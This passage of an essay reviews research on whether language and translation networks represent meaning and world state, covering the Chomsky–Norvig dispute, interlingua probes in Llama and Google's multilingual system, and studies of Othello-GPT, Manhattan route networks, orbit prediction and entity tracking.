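Rules also suited languages with little translated text. Brown said IBM had been lucky because English and French are similar and the parliamentary data already existed. He thought the work would have been much less successful with Japanese.

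### Chomsky and Norvig on what counts as success

The linguist Noam Chomsky reopened the argument at an MIT conference in 2011. He wanted explanations, and said that researchers who applied statistics to language counted approximating "unanalyzed data" as success, an idea he knew of nowhere else in the history of science. Norvig, who had switched to probabilistic methods after about 14 years of trying to make logical rules work, replied that accurate description has always been a large part of science.

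Part of their dispute was about what statistical models can do. In 1957 Chomsky argued that probability could not explain why "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, since neither sequence had ever occurred. Norvig reports that a simple statistical model trained on newspapers gave the first sequence a probability 200,000 times higher. In case the newspapers had quoted Chomsky's example, he trained a cruder model only on books published before 1955, and the first sequence was still about 10,000 times more probable.

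Norvig accepted another of Chomsky's objections, that a model that looks back a fixed number of words will fail to make a verb agree with its subject once the subject is too far away. English requires "she never fiddles" and "I never fiddle", however many times a writer inserts *ever* after *never*. Norvig replied that the objection applies only to models of that type, and that others can handle such sentences.

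The rest of the dispute was about explanation, and one of Norvig's own examples supports Chomsky more than Norvig admits. When n judges all shake hands with each other, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. For the US Supreme Court, which has nine judges, a table listing the answers for zero to nine judges is just as accurate as the formula. Norvig says that people might prefer either one, depending on how good they are at arithmetic, but that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a judge. The formula gives 45 handshakes for ten judges, a case the table doesn't cover. So an explanation can be more accurate than a description once the input changes.

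Chomsky exaggerated in the other direction when he said in a 2010 lecture that nobody would study bee communication by recording swarms and analysing the statistics. The linguist Mark Liberman replied in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* that Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for this research, had relied on close observation in natural settings and distrusted overly elaborate experiments. One of von Frisch's students recorded how a single bee spent each day of its 25-day life.

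Norvig concluded that engineering success is "evidence (but not proof)" that a model is scientifically right. This seems reasonable, and the strength of the evidence depends on how different the new cases are from the old ones.

### Do explicit models always lose to data?

Statistical systems slowly overtook hand-written grammars in open-ended translation between languages with plenty of text. Systems already in regular use still led the French and Spanish tests in 1994, and the decisive improvement came two decades later with far more data, faster computers and a different kind of model.

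Translation was also an unusually favourable task for learning. Governments had already paid professionals to translate millions of sentences, so each example came with a good answer. Wilks pointed out that few languages had so much bilingual text and that producing it specially would change the economics completely. Many tasks, such as diagnosing a fault in a new kind of machine, have no comparable record.

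The history is also weak evidence about explicit world models, because most of the losing systems had hardly any. Nirenburg's comparison with chess shows why this matters. The chess programs that beat the strategy-based ones may have contained little strategy, but they worked by searching through an exact, hand-written model of the board and the legal moves.

### Did the rule-based systems understand?

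This claim is partly true. A transfer system had an explicit model of sentence structure, and Candide's original word-based version had nothing comparable.

But a model of grammar falls far short of understanding what a text is about. The *gern* rule, for example, works equally well for a verb the linguists have just invented. A label that looks meaningful to a programmer also adds nothing by itself. Resnik reminded the 2013 audience of an old warning that writing EAT in capital letters in a program doesn't give the program any information about eating.

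The other half of the claim, that current systems do not understand, often relies on treating them as larger versions of the statistical ones. A phrase table stores fixed pairs of expressions, and Candide's language model could use only the two previous words. A large language model computes a new vector for each word from the text before it, which may run to thousands of words. Its output need not match any stored phrase, so the arguments from long-distance agreement and from the three-word window don't apply to it. It may or may not have a model of the world, and evidence that phrase tables lacked one doesn't help settle the question.

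### Does success in translation show that understanding is unnecessary?

Candide is the best example for people who think so. Its builders knew no French when they started, and its tables contained only relations between words and word forms. Even so, readers of its output answered 78 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly. Mercer suggested in 2013 that a French sentence can serve as the meaning of the English one, with nothing needed in between.

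But people supplied much of the understanding in this process. Canadian translators had worked out what each speech meant before they wrote the sentences that Candide learned from. Readers of the output then used their own knowledge to make sense of awkward English, and could probably guess some of the answers. The source text also gives a translation program the content it has to express, whereas a system that has to plan a journey or prove a theorem is given only the problem.

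Candide's success was also limited, with an adequacy score of 0.64. Neural systems translate far better, but this doesn't prove that excellent translation needs no understanding, because nobody can tell from the quality of the translations whether the networks represent meaning internally.

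## Whether translation networks represent meaning apart from any one language

Researchers have looked at the activity inside translation networks to find out whether they represent meaning. Interlingua systems used a language-neutral representation that their designers wrote by hand. A network that handles many languages might form a similar representation during training, with the same internal activity whether the text says *lemon*, *citron* or 柠檬. Or it might learn a separate mapping for each pair of languages, like the mappings in a transfer system.

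### Pairs the network had never seen

Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a single network on several language pairs at once. Their only change to the standard design was to add a marker at the start of each source sentence naming the target language. All the pairs shared the same weights and list of word fragments, and the input had no label for the source language.

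Google had a practical reason to use one network for many languages. It supported more than 100 languages, and translating every pair with a separate network would have required about 10,000 networks. In one test, a single network with 255 million weights handled 12 language pairs, and its scores were on average only 5.6 per cent lower than those of 12 separate networks with 3 billion weights in total.

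The team then tried zero-shot translation, meaning translation between two languages never paired in the training data. They took a network trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, and tested it on Portuguese to Spanish. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely the output's words and short phrases match a reference translation.

| Portuguese to Spanish | BLEU |
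|---|---|
| Zero-shot, after training on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish | 21.62 |
| Zero-shot, after training on both pairs in both directions | 24.75 |
| Phrase-based statistical system, translating through English | 28.99 |
| Neural networks, translating through English | 30.91 |
| Neural network trained on Portuguese–Spanish pairs | 31.50 |

Zero-shot translation worked, but translating through English worked better, even with the older statistical method. From Spanish to Japanese, zero-shot translation scored 9.14, about half the 18.00 for translation through English. Portuguese and Spanish share so much vocabulary and word order that a network could translate between them to some extent without representing meaning.

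Training in both directions raised the score by about 3 points, although the extra examples taught the network to read Spanish and write Portuguese, the reverse of the task. Johnson and colleagues believed that only a form of interlingua could explain this. Another possible explanation is that the second network had to learn to use the marker, because English sentences could become either Spanish or Portuguese. The first network could ignore the marker, since Portuguese always became English and English always became Spanish.

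The team also examined a network trained on English, Japanese and Korean. They took 74 sentences that existed in all three languages, had the network translate each version into the other two, and plotted nearly 10,000 of the vectors the decoder received. The vectors clustered by sentence, whatever the language. For example, the vectors from every translation of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere fell in one cluster.

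The results for the Portuguese–Spanish network were less clear. Many of its zero-shot translations lay in a separate region, and these tended to be worse. The correlation between a translation's quality and its distance from the same sentence in a trained pair was −0.42, so distance accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in quality.

The paper's abstract says that these analyses hint at a universal interlingua. Its conclusion makes the stronger claim that the networks learn "a form of interlingua representation", but the team also reported the separate region and said it needed more investigation. They did not test how altering the vectors would affect the translation, so the plots show that sentences with the same meaning had similar vectors but not that the network relied on the similarity.

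### English words in the middle layers

Large language models learn mostly from text in one language, which might affect any interlingua they form. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. They gave it four French words with their Chinese translations, then *fleur* ("flower") to translate into Chinese.

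The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, converting a vector into next-token probabilities, after every layer. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the first 40 gave no sensible word. The English word was the most likely from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar for other source languages and other model sizes.

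Wendler and colleagues were cautious about concluding that the model translates into English and then into Chinese, because the logit lens detects only the part of a vector that points towards output words. In the middle layers this part was small, so the lens could not detect most of each vector's content. They suggested that these layers represent concepts, and that the concepts lie closer to English words because the model learned mainly from English. The lens would then show *flower* even though the model had not translated anything into English.

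The way the software splits words into tokens may also contribute. When the task was to repeat a word, the Chinese word became likely as early as the English one, but for Russian the English word became likely first. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with 13 per cent of the Russian words.

### Putting a book into a prompt about a lemon

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the idea of shared concepts by intervention. Their basic experiment on the smallest Llama 2, which has 32 layers, went as follows:

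1. They gave the model five German words with their Italian translations, then the German word for *book*. The correct answer was *libro*.
2. Separately, they gave it five French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word for *lemon*. The correct answer was 柠檬.
3. They copied the vector at the end of the German–Italian prompt after a chosen layer, and put it in place of the vector at the same point in the French–Chinese prompt.
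4. They let the remaining layers run and recorded the probability of each possible answer.
5. They repeated this at every layer, for 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer where they swapped the vector | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | *Lemon* in Chinese (柠檬) |
| 12–16 | *Lemon* in Italian (*limone*) |
| 17–31 | *Book* in Italian (*libro*) |

Before layer 12, the copied vector contained nothing specific to its own translation task, so the later layers computed the whole answer from the French–Chinese prompt. From layer 12 it carried the output language but not yet the word, so the later layers took the concept of a lemon from the French–Chinese prompt and expressed it in Italian. From layer 17 the vector carried both the language and the word.

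The answer *limone* shows that the model can combine a language from one prompt with a concept from another. It could do this in two ways. It could represent the concept of a lemon independently of any language and then express it in Italian, like an interlingua system. Or it could represent the concept in a form specific to French and then map that form to Italian, like a transfer system.

To separate these possibilities, Dumas and colleagues moved to the vectors at the word being translated. They took these from prompts that gave *book* in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, averaged them, and put the average into the French–Chinese prompt in place of the lemon. If each vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

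average = *book* + average of the five language parts

and the concept survives. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a muddle that no mapping between two languages can handle. In fact the Chinese word for *book* became more likely than when they inserted a single German vector. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages gave no such improvement. The researchers found the same benefit from averaging across languages in several other models, including Aya 23, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

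A weakness of this test is that Chinese was both the output language and one of the five source languages, so one of the averaged vectors came from the word the model had to produce. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, they averaged vectors for the same word in Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish, and had the model write a definition in French. These definitions were about as similar to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when given the French word itself.

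These experiments used simple words for familiar things, not words like *Waldeinsamkeit*, German for the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no ready equivalent in most languages. Dumas and colleagues also mention a study of how models recall facts, in which the concept entered before the output language, so the order in the table may be specific to translation.

### The opposite of *small*

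*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also examined how the model completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. According to Balashov, many of the same features were active in all three languages, including some for smallness and some for finding an opposite. Other features represented the language of the prompt.

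The researchers then changed each component separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of *small*. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of *hot*. Changing the language features changed the language of the answer. The model therefore used the same operation to find opposites of different concepts and in different languages, which is more than a shared dictionary would provide.

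English still had an advantage. The features for expressing bigness had a stronger direct effect on the word *big* than on *grand* or 大, and the model relied more on its language features to produce the French and Chinese words. So the bias towards English may lie partly in the step from concept to word, and the concept itself may be more neutral. This would help explain why Wendler's team found English words in the middle layers, because the logit lens applies the final part of that step early.

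*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) supports this division. The study trained a series of models on different mixtures of languages and found nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific processing in the later layers. Its tracing method, like the Anthropic team's, only approximates the original model.

### How a model learns to translate without being trained for it

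Balashov proposes that language models learn to translate in two ways, although most of their training text is in one language at a time. Local learning uses text that appears near its translation, such as an English paragraph followed by the same paragraph in Spanish. Global learning uses separate texts in different languages about the same things. English and German articles on climate change mention similar facts in a similar order, and a network can predict both better if it represents them in similar ways. He thinks each kind of learning helps the other, because training constantly alternates between them.

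The evidence for local learning is strong. Balashov cites a Google study by Briakou and colleagues, who searched the training text of PaLM, an earlier language model. Only 0.34 per cent of the passages contained a sentence with its translation, but those passages held more than 30 million sentence pairs between English and 44 other languages. The researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without these pairs. Without them, the version with 1 billion weights scored about 7.4 BLEU points lower when translating into English, while the version with 8 billion scored only 2 or 3 points lower.

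Balashov takes this difference as a sign that larger models depend more on global learning. He predicts that still larger ones would lose even less, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The evidence for global learning is more mixed. In one experiment, small networks learned several artificial languages from separate texts and formed no common representation. When the researchers added a few tokens that all the languages shared, the representations became much more similar. Names, numbers and borrowed words might play this role in real text. In another experiment, tiny networks either merged the same facts across languages or stored them separately, and only the networks that merged them could reliably use in one language what they had learned in another. The networks tended to keep facts separate when the language was easy to identify and helped to predict the answer. Training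 on several languages therefore does not automatically produce a shared representation.

Balashov also expects local learning to produce literal or standard translations and global learning to produce freer ones. This difference would be hard to use as a test, because a network could learn the standard translation of a common idiom either from paired examples or from many separate texts that use the idiom or its translation in similar situations. He proposes a better test, in which researchers would further train one copy of a model on a new pair of languages using only paired sentences and another copy using only unpaired text, then compare their translations.

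His account explains where the ability comes from, which is a separate question from how the network represents meaning. Google's network learned only from sentence pairs and still formed a representation partly shared across languages, so evidence for local learning doesn't count against an interlingua.

### Languages with little text

If Balashov is right, languages with little text are at a disadvantage in both kinds of learning. In PaLM's training text, languages with fewer documents also had fewer translations. French and Spanish had millions of sentence pairs, while Gujarati had only thousands.

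*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) suggests that the shared representation is also worse for such languages. It compares 30 languages in nine open models with up to 12 billion weights. The languages include Luganda, Ewe and Wolof, each of which has fewer than 100 million characters in a large collection of web text. The study measures how similar the directions of the vectors are and how evenly they spread out, since vectors that crowd together are harder to tell apart. It reports deficiencies in the representations of languages with little data and tests changes to training that might correct them. These measurements alone don't show how much the arrangement of the vectors contributes to bad translations.

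*When Meanings Meet* (2026) tracks how shared concepts develop during training. Even early versions of the model could follow the study's simple task, especially in languages with plenty of data. The paper cautions that shared representations may form and behave differently when a model translates whole sentences, and that other classes of word need separate study.

The limit may also depend on how much languages differ in their concepts. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) argues that, in theory, a network can take in more languages without needing more capacity to represent meaning. But the argument assumes that all languages have the same concepts, related in the same ways, and the paper acknowledges that real languages may need extra ones. Designers of interlinguas had the same difficulty with *rincón* and *esquina*, the Spanish words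 for inside and outside corners.

### How a learned interlingua differs from a designed one

A linguist who found that one symbol in a hand-written interlingua covered both kinds of corner could replace it with two. Each vector in the smallest Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers, none of them labelled "corner". Researchers can change a concept by copying activity from another prompt, as Dumas's team did, but they have no list of the model's concepts to correct.

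A learned interlingua is also approximate. Sentences with the same meaning have similar but not identical vectors, and the similarity varies with the languages and the sentence. One advantage of this is that Google's network still produced a translation, though usually a worse one, when a sentence's vectors were far from those of the trained pairs. The early Grenoble system produced no translation when its semantic analysis failed.

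There may not be a single correct interlingua for networks to learn. Balashov draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that several incompatible translation manuals could fit all the evidence about how people speak. Similarly, a body of text may allow many slightly different ways of lining up two languages, and two networks could learn different ones and both translate well.

### Neutral concepts, English concepts or word use

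The swap experiments are good evidence that language models share representations across languages and use them, at least for simple words. They count against the idea that a model has only a separate mapping for each pair of languages. But people still interpret the shared part in three ways: as a neutral space of concepts, as a space whose concepts follow the distinctions that English makes, or as a summary of how people use words. *Lemon* and *citron* both appear near words for yellow, sour and fruit, so a network that represented only which words appear together would give them similar vectors. Averaging those vectors would work under any of the three interpretations.

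An experiment on words for corners could test whether a network's concepts are language-neutral or follow English. Spanish and Japanese both distinguish an inside corner (*rincón*, *sumi*) from an outside one (*esquina*, *kado*), while English usually uses one word for both. Researchers could train several networks on the same Spanish and Japanese text but different amounts of English. In each network, they would then copy the vector for *rincón* into a prompt for translating another word into Japanese. If the concepts are neutral, every network should produce *sumi*. If they follow English, the networks trained on more English should confuse *sumi* with *kado* more often.

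Researchers need whole sentences to test whether the shared part is more than a summary of word use, because a single word doesn't show who did what. Sam is the subject of both "Sam likes Anna" and *Sam plaît à Anna*, but in the French sentence Anna has the feeling. An experimenter could copy the activity at *Sam* from the English sentence into the French one, then ask the model who likes whom. If that activity represents Sam as the person with the feeling, the answer should change from Anna liking Sam to Sam liking Anna. If it represents only the name and its place as the subject, the answer should stay the same. The experimenter would have to repeat this with many verbs and languages, because a network could have learned the reversal for *plaire* as a special case, just as the transfer system had a rule for it.

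## Whether networks recover the rules of games, street maps and physics

In a board game, researchers can compare a network's internal activity with the actual position, because a short program can work out which disc is on which square after any list of legal moves. They can make similar comparisons with a street map, or with planets that obey a known law. There is no comparable way to check what a sentence means, so researchers can agree that a network shares representations across languages and still disagree about what they represent. Keyon Vafa, who led two of the main studies, explained in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) that his team "needed test beds where we know what the world model is".

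Small domains also give researchers control over the training data. If a large language model correctly answers a question about Manhattan, it may have learned the answer from a web page. Most of the networks in these experiments started with random weights and trained only on moves, turns or positions.

### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change several squares, and a list of moves doesn't include the colour of any disc.

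In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each square where a player can move was one token. The network received no rules or board, and nothing in its input indicated which squares are neighbours. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

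The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

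The researchers then tested whether the network represented the board. They trained a probe to predict whether a given square was black, white or empty from the 512 numbers in the vector for the latest move. A simple probe, which only computes weighted sums, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. A more powerful one, with an extra layer of units, got only 1.7 per cent wrong at its best. A powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, so the team also tried it on an untrained network. The probe got about 26 per cent wrong there, so most of its success depended on something Othello-GPT had learned.

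This made the board decodable, meaning that a probe could recover it. To find out whether the network also used this record of the board, the researchers edited it. Suppose C4 holds my disc, D4 holds my opponent's and E4 is empty. I can play at E4, because that traps D4 between two of my discs. If D4 were already mine, the move would trap nothing in that row and might be illegal. The researchers adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They repeated this in the later layers, because those layers could otherwise have restored the original board from the earlier moves.

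The network's predictions changed to fit the edited board. They averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed, whereas its original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network can't have memorised the legal moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it computes its moves from its internal representation of the board.

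### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form because the simple probe had failed. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the form was simple but the probe's categories were wrong. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A simple probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for "black", "white" and "empty".

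Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves needs to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's but has little need to track which colour they are. A probe for black discs would have to reverse its output after every turn, which it can't do if it only computes a weighted sum of the network's activations.

The simpler reading also made editing easier. Adding one fixed vector for "mine" to the network's activity changed the owner of a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc.

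But the network doesn't always compute the whole board before finding the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Late in the game, most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a rough rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough to find them. Editing the board still changed the predictions at this stage, which suggests that the network uses both the board and a rule of this kind.

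The students whose analysis Mitchell cites found many such local rules in the same kind of network. An invented example of such a rule is that if a player with a disc on C4 has just moved to E4, any disc on D4 now belongs to that player. This is compatible with the editing results, because earlier layers could fill in the board using hundreds of local rules, and later layers could then use that board to find legal moves. The network would have an internal model of the board, but the model would be wrong wherever the rules failed.

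Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. The original result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one network.

### Two routes to the same junction

Choosing legal moves can be a very weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

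Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, a system with a correct model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow at least one continuation after one sequence but not after the other. A representation that meets both conditions is coherent.

Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions. The researchers wrote each route as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random routes. A third learned from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and behaved much like the first. If two taxis bound for the same hotel reach the same junction, one from the north and one from the west, the network should allow the same onward routes for both.

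| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions that a probe identified | 91% | 99% |
| Score for the same continuations from the same place (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share of the real differences between two places that the network recognised | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
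| Valid routes with a 50% chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 97% |

Both networks gave nearly perfect directions, and the first found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time between pairs of places it had never had to link before. But neither had a coherent map. The network trained on wandering routes could tell different places apart almost perfectly, but for half the places tested, it failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent.

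In the study's best-known figure, Vafa told MIT that closing 1 per cent of streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. In the published experiment, however, the 1 per cent is the chance at each turn that the researchers replaced the network's choice with another legal one. The share of valid routes fell to 69 per cent when they picked the replacement at random and to 66 per cent when they picked the turn the network ranked lowest.

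The 69 per cent figure overstates how well the network handled detours. Judging by the size of the training set, a typical route had about 38 turns. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of journeys would include at least one (1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32). About the same share of journeys failed. This rough estimate suggests that the network hardly ever recovered from a detour, although a valid route to the destination always remained.

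The researchers also drew the map implied by the routes of the network trained on wandering routes, adding a false street only when the real ones couldn't account for a route. This map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, which shows that the network's errors were not just occasional random mistakes.

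The published map and the collapse at 1 per cent come from different networks, though accounts of the study tend to conflate them. The network whose map had impossible streets handled detours very well, so an incoherent map can be good enough for driving, even on disrupted routes.

The network may have failed on detours because training only on shortest routes didn't require it to learn which other turns are legal. But that doesn't explain why it allowed different continuations after two routes to the same junction when the destination was the same.

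Of the two versions of Othello-GPT, the one trained on random games passed the same test, and it kept playing almost perfectly when the researchers forced unexpected moves. The one trained on championship games failed to group together most openings that lead to the same board, and it failed immediately when the researchers forced moves. Vafa suggested that random players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so their games show the full range of possible moves. Nanda and colleagues' evidence comes from the random-game version, which is the more favourable case.

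Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" and "Bob is in seat 2 and Cat is in seat 3" imply the same arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating equivalent descriptions alike.

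### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His laws predict where a planet will be, but they don't apply to a cannonball. Isaac Newton later found a law for the force between any two bodies:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Combined with Newton's laws of motion, this formula yields Kepler's ellipses and also applies to cannonballs, tides and satellites. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa said that Kepler's and Newton's models both worked well on the original task, but that Newton's ideas could "generalize to new tasks".

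In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian mechanics behind them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

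The researchers then trained the network a little further on a task for which Newton's law would be useful. They gave it the correct force on each planet at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although a network that already represented the quantities in Newton's law should need few examples. The team did the same for the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's formula every time.

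The comparison is not entirely fair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but also needs more force to change its course. The positions therefore contain little information about the planet's mass, which the force formula requires and which the comparison system received directly. This missing information could explain some of the errors, but it can't easily explain why three formulas left out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

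The network had 20 billion tokens of training data, so a shortage of examples probably did not cause the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, set out to explain the failure, whose cause was still unclear. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravitation, after its designers built Newton's laws of motion into it.

### How much of the state a network keeps

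A network trained to predict the next step may learn only the differences that affect the next step. Two different Othello boards, for example, can allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks further to report the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong but still gave a board with the correct set of legal moves.

The team also gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a small number of examples. A network that classifies games by their boards should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. Learning Othello had therefore not made the transformer more likely to give such games the same label on a new task.

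This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 result, in which the version trained on random games did treat such games alike. The earlier test concerned the task the network was trained for, and a network can use a representation of the board to choose legal moves without relying on it when learning something else. Further training also changes the weights, so the poor score may mean that other features were easier to adapt, even though the network did represent the board.

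Vafa's simplest example is a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". A network has to track the frog's position from these calls alone. Networks did well with two or three pads and worse with five, and the transformer did worse than designs that update a running summary after each call.

Transformers can also keep more information than they need to predict the next step. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a walker moves one square at a time and must reach a fixed point after exactly 20 steps. The best prediction of its future depends only on its position and how many steps are left. In one version, obstacles mean that the walker can only move up or down at three different squares, with the same probabilities at each. Its later moves depend on which of the three squares it is on. The transformers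 represented the three squares differently, even though they were trained only to predict the next step, which didn't require telling them apart.

They did so by averaging the moves so far in the first layer. "Right, right, up" gives an average displacement of two-thirds of a square to the right and one-third upwards. "Up, right, right" gives the same result, so different routes to a square produce nearly the same vector. Later layers turn the position and the time into probabilities for the next move. The statistics of the walks therefore shape the representation first around what matters for the whole future and then around what matters for the next step.

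This may also help explain why Manhattan was harder. The order of the moves doesn't affect where the walker ends up on an open grid, but it does on irregular streets. In Othello, too, each move can change the effect of the next, so simple averaging won't give the right state in either case.

A probe can recover a fact that makes up only a small part of a vector, so the researchers also checked how much of the activity consisted of position and time. They predicted the whole vector from position and time, with an R² between 0.86 and 0.99. Recurrent networks, which keep a running summary, predicted the walks equally well. Their activity also contained the position, but mixed with a lot of other information. Two networks can therefore make equally good predictions while organising the same information differently. The study did not edit the activity or test the networks on unfamiliar kinds of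 walk.

### Stories and simulated shops

People reading a story also keep track of a changing state. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested this in people and in ordinary language models. In one story, Sophia puts a key in a blue basket, where she notices a photo. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. The researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to two continuations, one where she later takes the key from the box and one where she takes it from somewhere else.

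Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5 per cent, close to chance, for the smallest model to 89.6 per cent for the largest. The Pythia model with 410 million weights matched the human participants, who averaged 79 per cent under a time limit. Two newer models with about 70 billion weights made almost no errors.

Simple word association can't explain these results. Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points when the researchers replaced the objects with invented words, such as *pothlard*, or with implausible ones, such as a volcano. But a system could still answer the published examples correctly by finding the object's last move and taking the container named after *to* or *into*, which requires no model of the room. In a harder story, Sophia could carry the box to the attic before the system is asked where the key is. Because the researchers checked only the models' answers,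 the study can't show which method the models used.

Probing the models would also need care. Drożdż and Heilbron note that an earlier team decoded the states of objects from networks' activity, but that most of the reported accuracy later turned out to come from trivial cases.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to simulate environments in text. The model receives a history of actions and writes what happens next, such as what someone finds on opening a drawer. After this training, one model's answers exactly matched the real program's output 99.9 per cent of the time in a simulated household and 98.6 per cent in a set of science tasks. In less predictable settings, the figures fell to 79 per cent for an online shop and 49 per cent for calls to software tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three examples in its prompt and no special training,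 matched 77 per cent of the time in the household and 73 per cent on the science tasks. Some of its errors may have been differences of style, since the wording had to match exactly.

Even at 98.6 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of 30 correct steps in a row is only about 65 per cent if the errors are independent. The researchers therefore had AI agents carry out tasks inside the simulation and then replayed the same actions in the real program. In the household program, the replayed actions succeeded 96 per cent as often as agents working directly in the real program. The figure was 91 per cent for the science tasks but only 67 per cent for the shop. For one agent, supplying real search results at the start raised the shop figure from 56 to nearly 100 per cent. The simulator's errors in the shop apparently came mainly from lacking information about the products, rather than from errors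 about how shopping works.

It also worked well with new room layouts and new types of room, but less well with unfamiliar behaviour. The training data came from one capable agent, GPT-4o, and the simulation was less reliable for a weaker agent that took less sensible actions. Training on a mixture of agents raised the weaker agent's figure from 49 to 81 per cent on the science tasks. As with Othello and the taxis, more varied training produced a more reliable model. In the household and science environments, though, the simulator received a full description of the starting state, so it only had to keep that description up to date.

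### Decodable, used and coherent

The table scores each network on the three properties. "Not tested" means that the experiments described here give no direct evidence.

| Network | Decodable | Used | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | Yes | Yes, edits change the legal moves | Yes in its own game, but a similar network failed on a new task |
| Othello, championship games | Mostly, about 91% of squares | Some evidence from edits | No |
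| Taxi, shortest routes | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Taxi, random wandering | Yes | Not tested | Partly |
| Orbits | Not tested | Not tested | No, the implied law changed with the sample |
| Grid walkers (transformers) | Yes | Not tested by editing | Largely, on familiar walks |
| Language models reading stories | Not tested | Not tested | Answers fit a coherent model, but also a cheap rule |
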